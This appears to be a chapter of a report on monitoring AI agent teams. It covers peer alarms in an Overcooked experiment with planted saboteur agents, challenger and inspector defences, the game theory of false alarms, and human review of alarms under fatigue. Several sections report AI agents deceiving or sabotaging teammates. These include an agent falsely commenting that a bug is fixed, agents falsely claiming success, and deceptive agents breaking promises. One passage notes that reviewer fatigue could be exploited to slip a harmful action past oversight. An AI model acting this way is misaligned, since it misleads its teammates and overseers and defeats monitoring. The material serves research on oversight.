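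## When teammates monitor one another

Most of the monitors described so far are outside the team. Teammates can also watch each other and raise an alarm in the team's chat when something looks wrong. This requires no extra software, but the agents that raise and answer alarms are also doing the work, so a false alarm takes time away from the task.

### Kitchen teams with one bad teammate

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) measured this loss in teams of four agents playing a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each team had 180 seconds and at most 250 actions to serve as many onion-and-tomato soups as it could. Player 1 fetched onions, Player 2 fetched tomatoes, Player 3 sliced them and took the slices to the pots, and Player 4 cooked and served.

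All four agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. One call to the model chose an agent's next goal, and a separate call wrote its chat messages. An agent wrote a message when a teammate addressed it, or when simple rules detected possible trouble, such as a stalled pot or a stuck player. The rules only prompted the agent to look, and it had to work out what was wrong from the map, recent actions and chat.

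In three quarters of the episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions to misbehave in one of three ways:

- The Reneger agrees to a task in chat and then does something else.
- The Misallocator does its own job but also takes over its teammates' steps, and says it is helping if anyone objects.
- The Disruptor keeps to its role and stays cooperative in chat, but leaves ingredients on random empty tables instead of where the next agent needs them.

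Each culprit broke the rules in about 30% of the relevant steps, while an ordinary Player 2 appeared to break them in 6.5%. No message could change the culprit's behaviour, so a team could recover only by working around it.

The other agents received either a weak or a strong monitoring prompt. The weak prompt asked them to point out the bottleneck and ask the teammate in charge of that task to deal with it. The strong prompt asked them to name the responsible teammate, describe the problem and give one instruction for fixing it, all in a single message. Heo and colleagues ran 30 episodes for every combination of three kitchen layouts, four kinds of team (one for each culprit and one with no culprit) and two prompts, or 720 episodes in total.

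### Naming the culprit and the problem

The teams nearly always named the culprit at some point but often failed to say what it was doing wrong. The table covers the episodes with the weak prompt.

| Culprit | A message named Player 2 | The same message also described the problem | It also gave an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% | 12% |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% | 20% |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% | 13% |

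Teams named the Disruptor most often but recovered from it least. After the first sign that a team had noticed a problem, its rate of serving soups clearly improved with the Reneger, improved a little with the Misallocator, and hardly changed with the Disruptor.

The Reneger was easy to work around because its teammates could compare what it had just promised with what was on the map. In one message, a teammate told Player 2 that the tomatoes were already in the pot and said it would serve. The message both corrected the team's understanding of the kitchen and reassigned the work. In 48% of the correction messages about the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plans instead of giving Player 2 an order. With the Disruptor, teams repeated the same request without adding information in 64 of 90 episodes. They could see that a tomato slice was missing, but the cause was an item left on the wrong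 table several steps earlier.

The naming figures probably overstate how well the teams identified culprits, because the prompts told agents to address a specific player by name and asking Player 2 for tomatoes is a normal request in this kitchen. The annotators coded only episodes with a culprit, so the figures don't show how often teammates would have named an innocent Player 2. The link between describing a problem and recovering from it may not be causal, since obvious problems are easier both to describe and to work around.

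### When strong monitoring is worth its cost

The strong prompt required the kind of message that was associated with recovery. It helped against two kinds of culprit but did serious harm when there was no culprit. The last column of the table assumes that the culprit in that row is the only kind a team might have.

| Team | Soups with weak prompt | Soups with strong prompt | Change | Strong prompt pays if the culprit is present in more than |
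|---|---|---|---|---|
| No culprit | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 | |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 | −0.2 | Never |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 | 67% of episodes |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 | +2.1 | 59% of episodes |

The break-even shares come from the same condition as for automatic interventions, with soups gained and lost replacing the recovery and disruption rates. For the Disruptor, the break-even share is 3.0 / (3.0 + 2.1) = 59%. If only 1 episode in 10 had a Disruptor, strong monitoring would lose about 2.5 soups per episode on average. If the three culprits were equally common, strong monitoring would produce a net gain only if more than 73% of episodes had one.

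Heo and colleagues use the chat logs to explain the loss. Under the strong prompt, agents mistook ordinary delays and detours for a teammate's failures and issued unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted two agents, because one had to stop to write it and the other had to stop to respond. Under the weak prompt, the same small problems would mostly have been resolved without correction. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with an experiment that varied only the interruptions.

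Early accusations go wrong partly because ordinary teammates also act oddly. Player 2 broke a rule in 31.2% of relevant steps as a Disruptor and in 6.5% as an ordinary teammate, so an odd action is 4.8 times as likely from a Disruptor. If 1 team in 10 has a Disruptor, one odd action raises the probability of a Disruptor from 10% to only 35%, and an accusation at that point would be wrong about two times in three. A second odd action in a row would raise the probability to 72% if the two were independent.

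A team could therefore start with the weak prompt and switch to the strong one after an alarm. Heo and colleagues suggest basing the alarm on the state of the whole kitchen, such as a drop in output or a build-up of misplaced ingredients. If switching partway through had the same effects as using the strong prompt from the start, it would do more good than harm on average whenever an alarm had at least a 59% chance of being real. The monitor from the 1,000-run example would reach that precision if about 15% of the teams had a Disruptor. A late switch would probably help less, because the team would already have lost time to misplaced ingredients.

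### How far to trust the kitchen results

An appendix to *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* gives different averages from those above for the same model with the weak prompt, and the inconsistency is unresolved. The appendix averages are 7.4 soups with no culprit, 6.0 with the Reneger, 6.3 with the Misallocator and 4.7 with the Disruptor. Compared with these, teams with the strong prompt still make 2.4 fewer soups when there is no culprit, but they make only 0.1 more with the Disruptor, and the break-even share rises from 59% to 96%. The harm to healthy teams is therefore better established than the benefit to teams with a Disruptor.

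The two prompts differ in more than strictness. The strong prompt listed role takeovers, broken promises and badly placed items as possible causes, which are the three misbehaviours in the experiment. A real team would rarely know in advance what to look for. The weak prompt told agents to consider doing the work themselves if a request had already failed, which may have saved time in healthy teams.

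The setting was also narrow, because the game has a short clock and any message that delays a cook can reduce the number of soups. Heo and colleagues repeated the weak-prompt episodes with two other GPT-5.4 models, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, and with each one the Disruptor did the most damage and took longest to detect. They did not test the strong prompt on these models, so nobody knows whether a more capable model would make as many needless accusations.

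The culprit was always Player 2, except in a pilot that varied the seat and ran five episodes per layout. In that pilot, teammates took 72 to 77 actions to name a Disruptor in the first two seats and about 120 to 140 in the two later seats. Heo and colleagues think the teams at first blamed the players who supplied the ingredients, which would be another case of agents attributing a real failure to the wrong teammate.

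### Process loss in human teams

People working together produce less than they could as a group. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), Ivan Steiner called this shortfall "process loss." Some of it comes from people making less effort in a group, and some from poor coordination. In brainstorming groups, for example, people produce fewer ideas than they would alone, partly because they can't think or speak freely while someone else is talking.

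Heo and colleagues compare the drawbacks of strong monitoring to process loss, and the comparison fits the coordination part well. A soup needs all four jobs, so a delay to one player can hold up everyone. Steiner called such tasks conjunctive. But the damage depends on whom an alarm interrupts. A question to a slicer with a queue of tomatoes delays the next soup, while a server waiting for a pot to fill can answer it without delaying anything. A team could reduce the loss by having an idle member investigate before anyone interrupts the busy ones.

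### Teammates who challenge and inspect messages

Mutual checking did almost no harm in an earlier experiment in which agents took turns. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted one faulty agent at a time in six kinds of team built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes directly into its messages.

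They then tested two defences. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's instructions that lets the agent dispute what its teammates send. The Inspector is an extra agent that checks and corrects every message before passing it on. The table shows the share of 164 programming problems solved by a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
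|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Coder with faulty instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Mistakes inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Using both defences recovered 96% of the loss from faulty instructions, and the healthy team did no worse. The Challenger alone lowered the healthy team's score by 1.6 points, a difference of two or three problems that could be due to chance. Even if that loss is real, the Challenger would do more good than harm as long as more than about 5% of teams had a faulty coder. The equivalent threshold for strong monitoring of Disruptors is 59%.

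Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The programming teams were not timed, so an agent could question a message without the delay affecting the score. The Inspector could also repair the faulty message, while the cooks could not change what Player 2 did. The extra model calls still take time and money, which the share of solved problems does not measure.

Unneeded checks can even be useful when the task pauses for them. In one case, Huang and colleagues inserted an obvious mistake next to a real one that nobody had noticed. A teammate objected to the inserted mistake, and the coder fixed both. In the kitchen, an agent that stops to look for one problem may also find another, but the soups are delayed meanwhile.

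Teammates can be poor judges of each other's work. The agents tended to trust comments in code over the code itself. In one example, a teammate reported a bug, the coder left it in place but added a comment saying it was fixed, and the teammate approved the code. Agents also found it hard to question a superior. In both of the teams where Huang and colleagues made the comparison, errors from the agent that gave instructions did more damage than errors from the agent that carried them out.

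How a team was organised affected how well it coped with errors. Across all the tasks, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in teams whose members all talked to each other, and 23.7% in teams that passed work down a line. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer and can compare them. The comparison gives it evidence about which agent is wrong, even if no agent reports a teammate.

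### Mistaken retaliation between agents with separate interests

Agents on a team may have different goals, especially when different organisations run them. An agent can then raise an alarm because a teammate seems to be putting its own interests first. Game theorists study this situation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

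Defecting scores more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, but in a repeated game each player can respond to the other's past behaviour. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes always cooperate and average 3 points per round.

Suppose now that each player has a small chance e of making the wrong move in any round. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then retaliates against B's defection, and they take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern.

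| Phase | Average points per round | What ends the phase | Share of rounds in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | A mistake by either player starts alternating defections | 1/4 |
| They take turns defecting | 2.5 | A mistaken cooperation restores peace, or a mistaken defection makes both defect | 1/2 |
| Both defect | 1 | A mistake by either player starts alternating defections | 1/4 |

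The shares follow from the chances of moving between phases. Peace ends with probability 2e per round, because either player can make the mistake. From alternating defections, the players return to peace with probability e and fall into mutual defection with probability e. For moves out of peace to balance moves back into it, alternating defections must be twice as common as peace. By the same argument, they must be twice as common as mutual defection. The average is therefore

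1/4 × 3 + 1/2 × 2.5 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.25

This average doesn't depend on the error rate. Rarer mistakes make each phase last longer, but they don't change the share of time the players spend in each phase over a long enough game. Two players who chose at random would also average 2.25. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) credits this result to Per Molander. Retaliating against every apparent defection therefore removes tit-for-tat's entire advantage over random play, even if only 1 move in 1,000 is a mistake.

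### How many apparent defections to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat avoids these feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection. It can't do this too often, because the other player would then gain by defecting on purpose. Two limits follow from the payoffs:

- A player who defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If the other player retaliates, the defector loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3). If the other player forgives with probability g, the expected penalty is 3 × (1 − g), which is at least 2 only if g is at most 1/3.
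- A player who always defects gets 5 points when the other forgives and 1 when it retaliates, an average of 1 + 4g. This is no better than the 3 points from cooperation only if g is at most 1/2.

The stricter limit is 1/3, so generous tit-for-tat forgives up to a third of apparent defections. The general formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives 1/3, although the figure in the entry's text is 25%.

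Forgiving a third of defections is enough to end feuds quickly. Players then retaliate against each defection with probability 2/3, so a mistake leads to two further defections on average. With an error rate of 1%, two such players average about 2.97 points per round instead of 2.25. The best amount of forgiveness also depends on who a player meets. When Grim simulated players who met only their neighbours and copied the most successful ones, strategies that forgave about two thirds of defections did best.

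Another approach is to require more evidence before retaliating. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. It finished ahead of tit-for-tat, which came sixth out of 21, in a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of changing. For the same reason, two odd actions in a row were much better grounds for accusing a cook than one.

Recovery from a mistake also depends on its source. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) analyses a strategy called contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who defects by accident accepts one retaliation without hitting back. Two such players return to cooperation almost at once. But the strategy fails when one player wrongly believes the other has defected, which is a false alarm in the strict sense, because the two players disagree about what happened. The other player has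 nothing to make up for, treats the retaliation as an unprovoked attack, and hits back.

### Judging intentions

A player could also estimate whether a defection was deliberate. Suppose the error rate is 10% and the other player intends to cooperate with probability p. The probability of a mistaken defection is then 0.1 × p, and that of a deliberate one carried out as intended is 0.9 × (1 − p). A mistake is the more likely explanation only if p is above 90%. By the same base-rate reasoning as before, a player should forgive a trusted partner for a defection that would justify suspicion of a less trusted one.

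In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built simple learning programs, not language models, that judge intentions in this way over several rounds. Against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, these programs cooperated more than programs that took every move at face value, until errors became very common. Against copies of themselves, they did well at an error rate of 5%, but mutual cooperation fell to 25% between error rates of 10% and 15%.

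The programs had not become worse at telling accidents from hostility. At 15%, a program that looked at five rounds of a cooperative partner would still forgive the pattern it saw 97% of the time. But each mistake led to some retaliation, which made the partner more hostile and justified further retaliation. By then most of the alarms were correct, because earlier false alarms had helped create the hostility the programs detected. Counting only the later alarms would make the monitoring look accurate.

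Letting the players talk can help stop this cycle. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of agents built on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, play 30 rounds with a 10% error rate. Agents instructed only to maximise their own points returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 when they couldn't talk and 0.22 when they could.

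Messages between teammates help only if they are honest. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a related game, four agents shared a supply of apples that lasted only if enough agents spent time cleaning. Allowing messages raised a deceptive agent's average score from 3.76 to 7.13 points per round and lowered the average of its three well-meaning teammates from 2.14 to 1.38. The teammates could not refuse to share with one particular player. An explanation from a suspected teammate is therefore useful evidence only if its past messages have matched its actions.

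### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Players sometimes have to punish apparent cheating even though they know it was probably bad luck. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members agree to limit production and keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much its rivals produce. The price drops if a rival secretly produces more, but also if demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms compete freely for a while, then return to the agreement.

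If the punishment is long enough, no firm gains by cheating, so none does. Weak demand then causes every price war, so every alarm is false. The firms still can't ignore the alarms, because without the threat of a price war each would start cheating.

In a simplified example with the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, each firm earns 3 points per round while all keep to the agreement and 1 during a price war, and a firm that cheats earns 5 for one round. The price falls below the trigger in 5% of rounds when everyone is honest and in 50% when someone cheats. Price wars must then last three rounds to make cheating unprofitable, because in a two-round war a cheater would lose less on average than the 2 points it gains. Honest firms spend 3 rounds in every 23 at war and average 2.74 points per round instead of 3. Since no firm cheats, every alarm is false and the alarm's precision is zero,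 yet the firms earn far more than the 1 point per round they would earn without an enforceable agreement.

The cost rule for thresholds doesn't cover this case, because it counts only the failures an alarm catches, and the cartel's alarm is valuable because of the failures it prevents. Someone who looked only at past alarms would conclude that they had all been mistakes and might switch the monitor off.

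### What carries over to a team with a shared goal

Deterrence is the part of this theory that applies least to teams of AI agents. If all the agents on a team want the same result, none of them gains from letting the others down, so punishment has nothing to deter. The formula for generous tit-for-tat leads to the same conclusion. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 to 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, the limit on how often to forgive a defection rises from a third to 100%. Mahadew and Shock likewise found that judging intentions made little difference in the Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating and gain nothing by exploiting each other.

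Even when agents forgive a teammate, somebody still has to correct its error. A wrong figure in the shared notes does the same damage whether an agent put it there by accident or on purpose. In a team with a shared goal, the monitor therefore needs to find the fault more than the intention behind it. The Reneger's teammates focused on the fault when they described what was already in the pot and took over the next job themselves.

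Chain reactions are a danger in agent teams, as they are in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An accused cook stops to defend itself or redoes work that was fine, rather than retaliating, and the next agent can mistake the delay for another failure. Waiting for a second sign of trouble helps in both settings if the first error would do little damage. A record that all the agents can read also helps, because it can settle disputes about whether an error happened, which contrite tit-for-tat can't resolve.

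Operators should be careful about assuming that agents share a goal. Agents from different companies may have different instructions, and an agent credited for finishing its own part quickly may leave problems for its teammates. Punishment can influence such agents only if they adjust to it. The culprits in the kitchen did not adjust, and their teams could not remove them or change their roles. Nobody has therefore tested whether strong monitoring would do better in a team that could replace the member it accuses.

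## When people have to review the alarms

Many alarms go to a person, who has to decide whether the failure is real. A false alarm takes time that the reviewer could have spent on a real failure, and it may change how the reviewer treats the next alarm.

### What fifty reviews can find

In the 1,000-run example, the monitor raises 170 alarms, of which 80 are real. Suppose the reviewer has time to read 50 runs.

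| How the reviewer chooses the 50 runs | Real failures found |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 runs | 5 |
| At random from the 170 alarms | 24 |
| At random from the top half of a ranked list, if that half contains 60 of the 80 real failures | 35 |
| From the top of a perfectly ranked list | 50 |

Even a perfect ranking leaves 30 detected failures unread. Reading all 170 runs would find them, but at 15 minutes per run, reading the 90 false alarms alone would take 22.5 hours.

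If every review takes equally long, ranking alarms by the probability that they are real finds the most failures, and ranking them by expected loss prevents the most harm. If review times differ, the operator can divide each alarm's weight by the time needed to check it. The destructive database command has a weight of 50, or about 0.8 per minute if checking it takes an hour. The duplicated work has a weight of only 3, but 1.5 per minute if checking it takes two minutes. The reviewer should then check the duplicated work first, unless the database command is about to run.

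Hospitals and security teams already spend a lot of time on alarms. Intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to them, according to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020). *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a US supercomputing centre where a security team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks. At one minute each, even 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours to read.

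### Finding false successes on a fixed budget

False successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it failed, are a good test of a review budget because the agent's final message gives no one a reason to check. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, by models from eight families, and 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps. Every run involved a single agent.

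| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail service | 1,288 | 45–48% |
| Telecom service | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

In telecom, the customer can also operate the equipment and see whether a repair worked, which may discourage false claims. But telecom had only 15 false successes and differs from the other settings in other ways. The AppWorld figure isn't the share among all AppWorld failures, because it covers only runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure, and only two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. The tau2-bench share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning often explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

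Advani asked five language models to judge whether the tau2-bench agents had completed their tasks, using several prompts. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's final message. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion. They rated a run as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

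The faster alternative is a classifier that learns which words and word pairs are typical of false successes. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes four seconds. The table shows what each method finds when a person reviews only the runs that method ranks as most suspicious.

| Share of runs flagged | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision | Judge: recall | Judge: precision |
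|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

Advani concludes that the classifier recovers 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the judge for the same review effort. This overstates the classifier's advantage, because the two were tested on different sets. The recall and precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's set and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of it.

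The AUROCs are easier to compare. On tasks the classifier had not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.83 and the best judge's was 0.64. If the scores followed the normal distributions assumed in signal detection theory, and 7% of runs were false successes, flagging 10% of runs with the classifier would find about 45% of the false successes, roughly twice the 20% found with the judge. The classifier's 72% in the table is better than this estimate, and would fit the AUROC of 0.94 it reached when the training and test runs shared the same tasks.

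Half of the classifier's alarms are false (a precision of 50%), so a reviewer reads two runs for every false success found, compared with about 14 if runs were picked at random. This makes the classifier useful for choosing what a person should read, but Advani advises against letting it act alone.

It also needs retraining for new kinds of work. A simpler version trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of false success, and the same number of failures that the agent admitted, raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. Collecting these examples also takes reviewers' time. If 7% of runs are false successes, a reviewer would have to read about 700 randomly chosen runs to find 50.

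### Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

The second cost is that people may stop taking alarms seriously. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in an alarm that is often false. Alarm fatigue is a broader term for slower or less careful responses after too many alarms.

In laboratory experiments, people who are told that an alarm is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time respond to roughly that share of its alarms. A reviewer who did this with the example monitor would respond to a random 47% of its alarms and miss 42 of the 80 detected failures. Layman and Roden (2023) review these experiments in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* and add that when people can't check an alarm, they tend to respond to every alarm or none.

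In Layman and Roden's own experiment, people could check the alarms. The 51 participants were recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists. Each judged 50 simulated security alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and had to decide which to pass on to a senior analyst. One group's set contained 25 false alarms and the other's contained 43.

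| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all the alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Share of real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |

The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Its precision was much lower, but the mix of alarms can explain this. On average, the other group passed on 78% of the real alarms and about 28% of the false ones. The same behaviour with 7 real alarms and 43 false ones would give a precision of 31%. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly, and the difference in the share of real alarms they caught was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that false alarms take time, but not that they make people careless. But it lasted less than an hour, and reviewers' habits may change over months.

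Field evidence from hospitals points more clearly to fatigue. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They found that 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on a general ward required no action. They then estimated how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room.

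| Alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that needed no action | Intensive care: response time | Ward: response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Fatigue may explain the delay, but nurses with such patients may also have been busier, and the study was too small to adjust for workload. The delay was uneven. On the ward, the median response took 8.3 minutes after 80 or more such alarms, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But nearly an hour passed before nurses had responded to three quarters of the alarms in the first group, compared with 18 minutes in the second. The danger may lie in the very late responses, which an operator who tracks only the median would miss.

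Air traffic controllers showed no such effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 warnings from five US facilities that two aircraft might come too close, and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore a real one or respond late. They often acted before the warning went off. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used a broader measure and estimated that 62% of these US warnings for aircraft between airports were nuisances.

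Controllers watch the aircraft anyway, so the warning is only a backup. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had to keep a simulated aircraft on course while an alert helped them look for traffic. When the alert gave more false alarms, they followed it less and flew better. Ignoring an unreliable alarm can free attention for other work, but it defeats the alarm's purpose. Unlike the controllers, people who review an agent team's alarms usually don't follow the agents' work, so they may learn of a failure only from the alarm.

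Security practitioners don't all mean the same thing when they complain about false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives. The interviews showed that most of these are benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects an event that has a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues classified 49% of their centre's alerts as benign triggers. An agent that deletes a database at the user's request would produce the same kind of alarm. A record of the user's request would show that the deletion was legitimate, which a more sensitive detector couldn't do.

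The best-known missed alarm in this field was at the American retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool found the malware that was stealing customers' card data, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The security staff had switched off the tool's ability to delete malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust of the tool may have played a part, but a single case can't show that false alarms were the reason nobody acted.

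Evidence that judgement gets worse over a working day is weaker. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) treats a fall in accuracy during a shift as one sign of fatigue, but supports this claim with analysts' own impressions instead of measurements.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If reviewers tire, asking them to check more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (June 2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a guard for a coding agent. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model, Claude Haiku, for the rest. Actions whose scores reach a threshold go to a person, and the others run automatically.

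Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Some were harmful commands in disguise, and others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. The labels were safe (42 actions), needs approval (52) and should be blocked (31). Each decision had a cost:

| Label | Cost if the action runs automatically | Cost if it goes to a person |
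|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Running every action automatically would cost 14.5 per action on average, and sending every action to a person would cost 0.58. With Haiku's scores, no threshold did better than sending everything. The guard sent only 26% of the safe actions to a person at a threshold of 35 and 88% at a threshold of 10, but to catch every dangerous action it had to send nearly all the safe ones. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, could safely let a few actions through. The result depends on Turan's choice of 50 as the cost and assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

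Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays. The next table shows what share of actions the guard should send to this reviewer to let the fewest dangerous ones through. Here, dangerous actions include those that need approval.

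| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This experiment used a formula to simulate a reviewer who gets tired, and no people took part. The finding that too much review does harm follows from the assumption that the reviewer's reliability falls quickly after a fixed number of reviews. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, although a real one could take a break or hand over to a colleague.

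The best shares in the table would not suit ordinary work either. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so even a perfect guard would have to send 66% of all actions to a person. Where dangerous actions are rare, the best share is probably much lower. Actions that need approval also count the same in this table as actions that should be blocked, even though mistakes on the second kind get ten times the weight in the first table.

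Turan also used three language models in place of human reviewers to see how far people might disagree about risk, with instructions to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52), and the majority matched Turan's labels 74% of the time. If fatigue works at all as the fatigue model assumes, an attacker could exploit it by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones.

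### What the remedies give up

Ranking alarms makes better use of a fixed review budget, but the alarms at the bottom of the list go unread. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranked security alerts in eight datasets by five clues: the rule's severity level, how many alerts the same machine or user had raised recently, how many different kinds of alert there were, how rare the alert was, and whether it came at irregular times. The combined ranking averaged an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.87 for the best single clue and 0.72 for severity alone. These clues require no training data, so an operator could try them on an agent team's alarms. However, Uetz and colleagues tested only the ranking, without human reviewers. A real failure that sets off one common alarm at regular intervals would end up near the bottom every time. Reserving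 a few reviews for random alarms from the bottom of the list would give reviewers a chance to find such failures.

Batching and delaying alarms reduce interruptions but slow the response. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting just over 30 seconds before sounding an alarm would have removed those alarms, but it would also have delayed every warning about a baby in real trouble. Limiting repeated alarms has a similar effect. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that security rules without such a limit make significantly more work for analysts. An agent team's operator could review alarms about a draft report together once a day, but a daily review would be too late for a payment that is about to go out.

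The quickest way to deal with a noisy alarm is to silence it in the circumstances where it is usually false, but these exceptions tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of the exceptions were still in place after three years, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a given method of attack. Of the exceptions based on a file's location or name, 64% would let an attacker with no special privileges avoid detection by choosing the right filename. An operator who silences alarms about deletions in a team's test folder could give the exception an expiry date, so that someone has to decide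 whether to renew it.

None of these measures shows what the monitor misses. Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks with the alert records, and even a careful reader could not have detected four of them from the network alerts. To find such cases, someone has to review a random sample of unflagged work, where failures are scarce. The example monitor leaves 830 runs unflagged, and 20 of them failed. If a reviewer uses 10 of the 50 reviews on unflagged runs, the team finds between four and five fewer real failures on average, and those 10 runs will usually include no failures. After ten such rounds, the reviewer would have read 100 unflagged runs and found two or three failures, enough for only a rough estimate of the monitor's recall.

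Planting known failures gives faster results. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) does this for security teams by injecting artificial attacks and measuring how well analysts identify and investigate them. This tests the reviewers as well as the monitor, so an operator could measure fatigue by comparing how many planted failures people catch early and late in a shift. However, planted failures take time away from real cases, and a team that handles them well may still miss natural failures.

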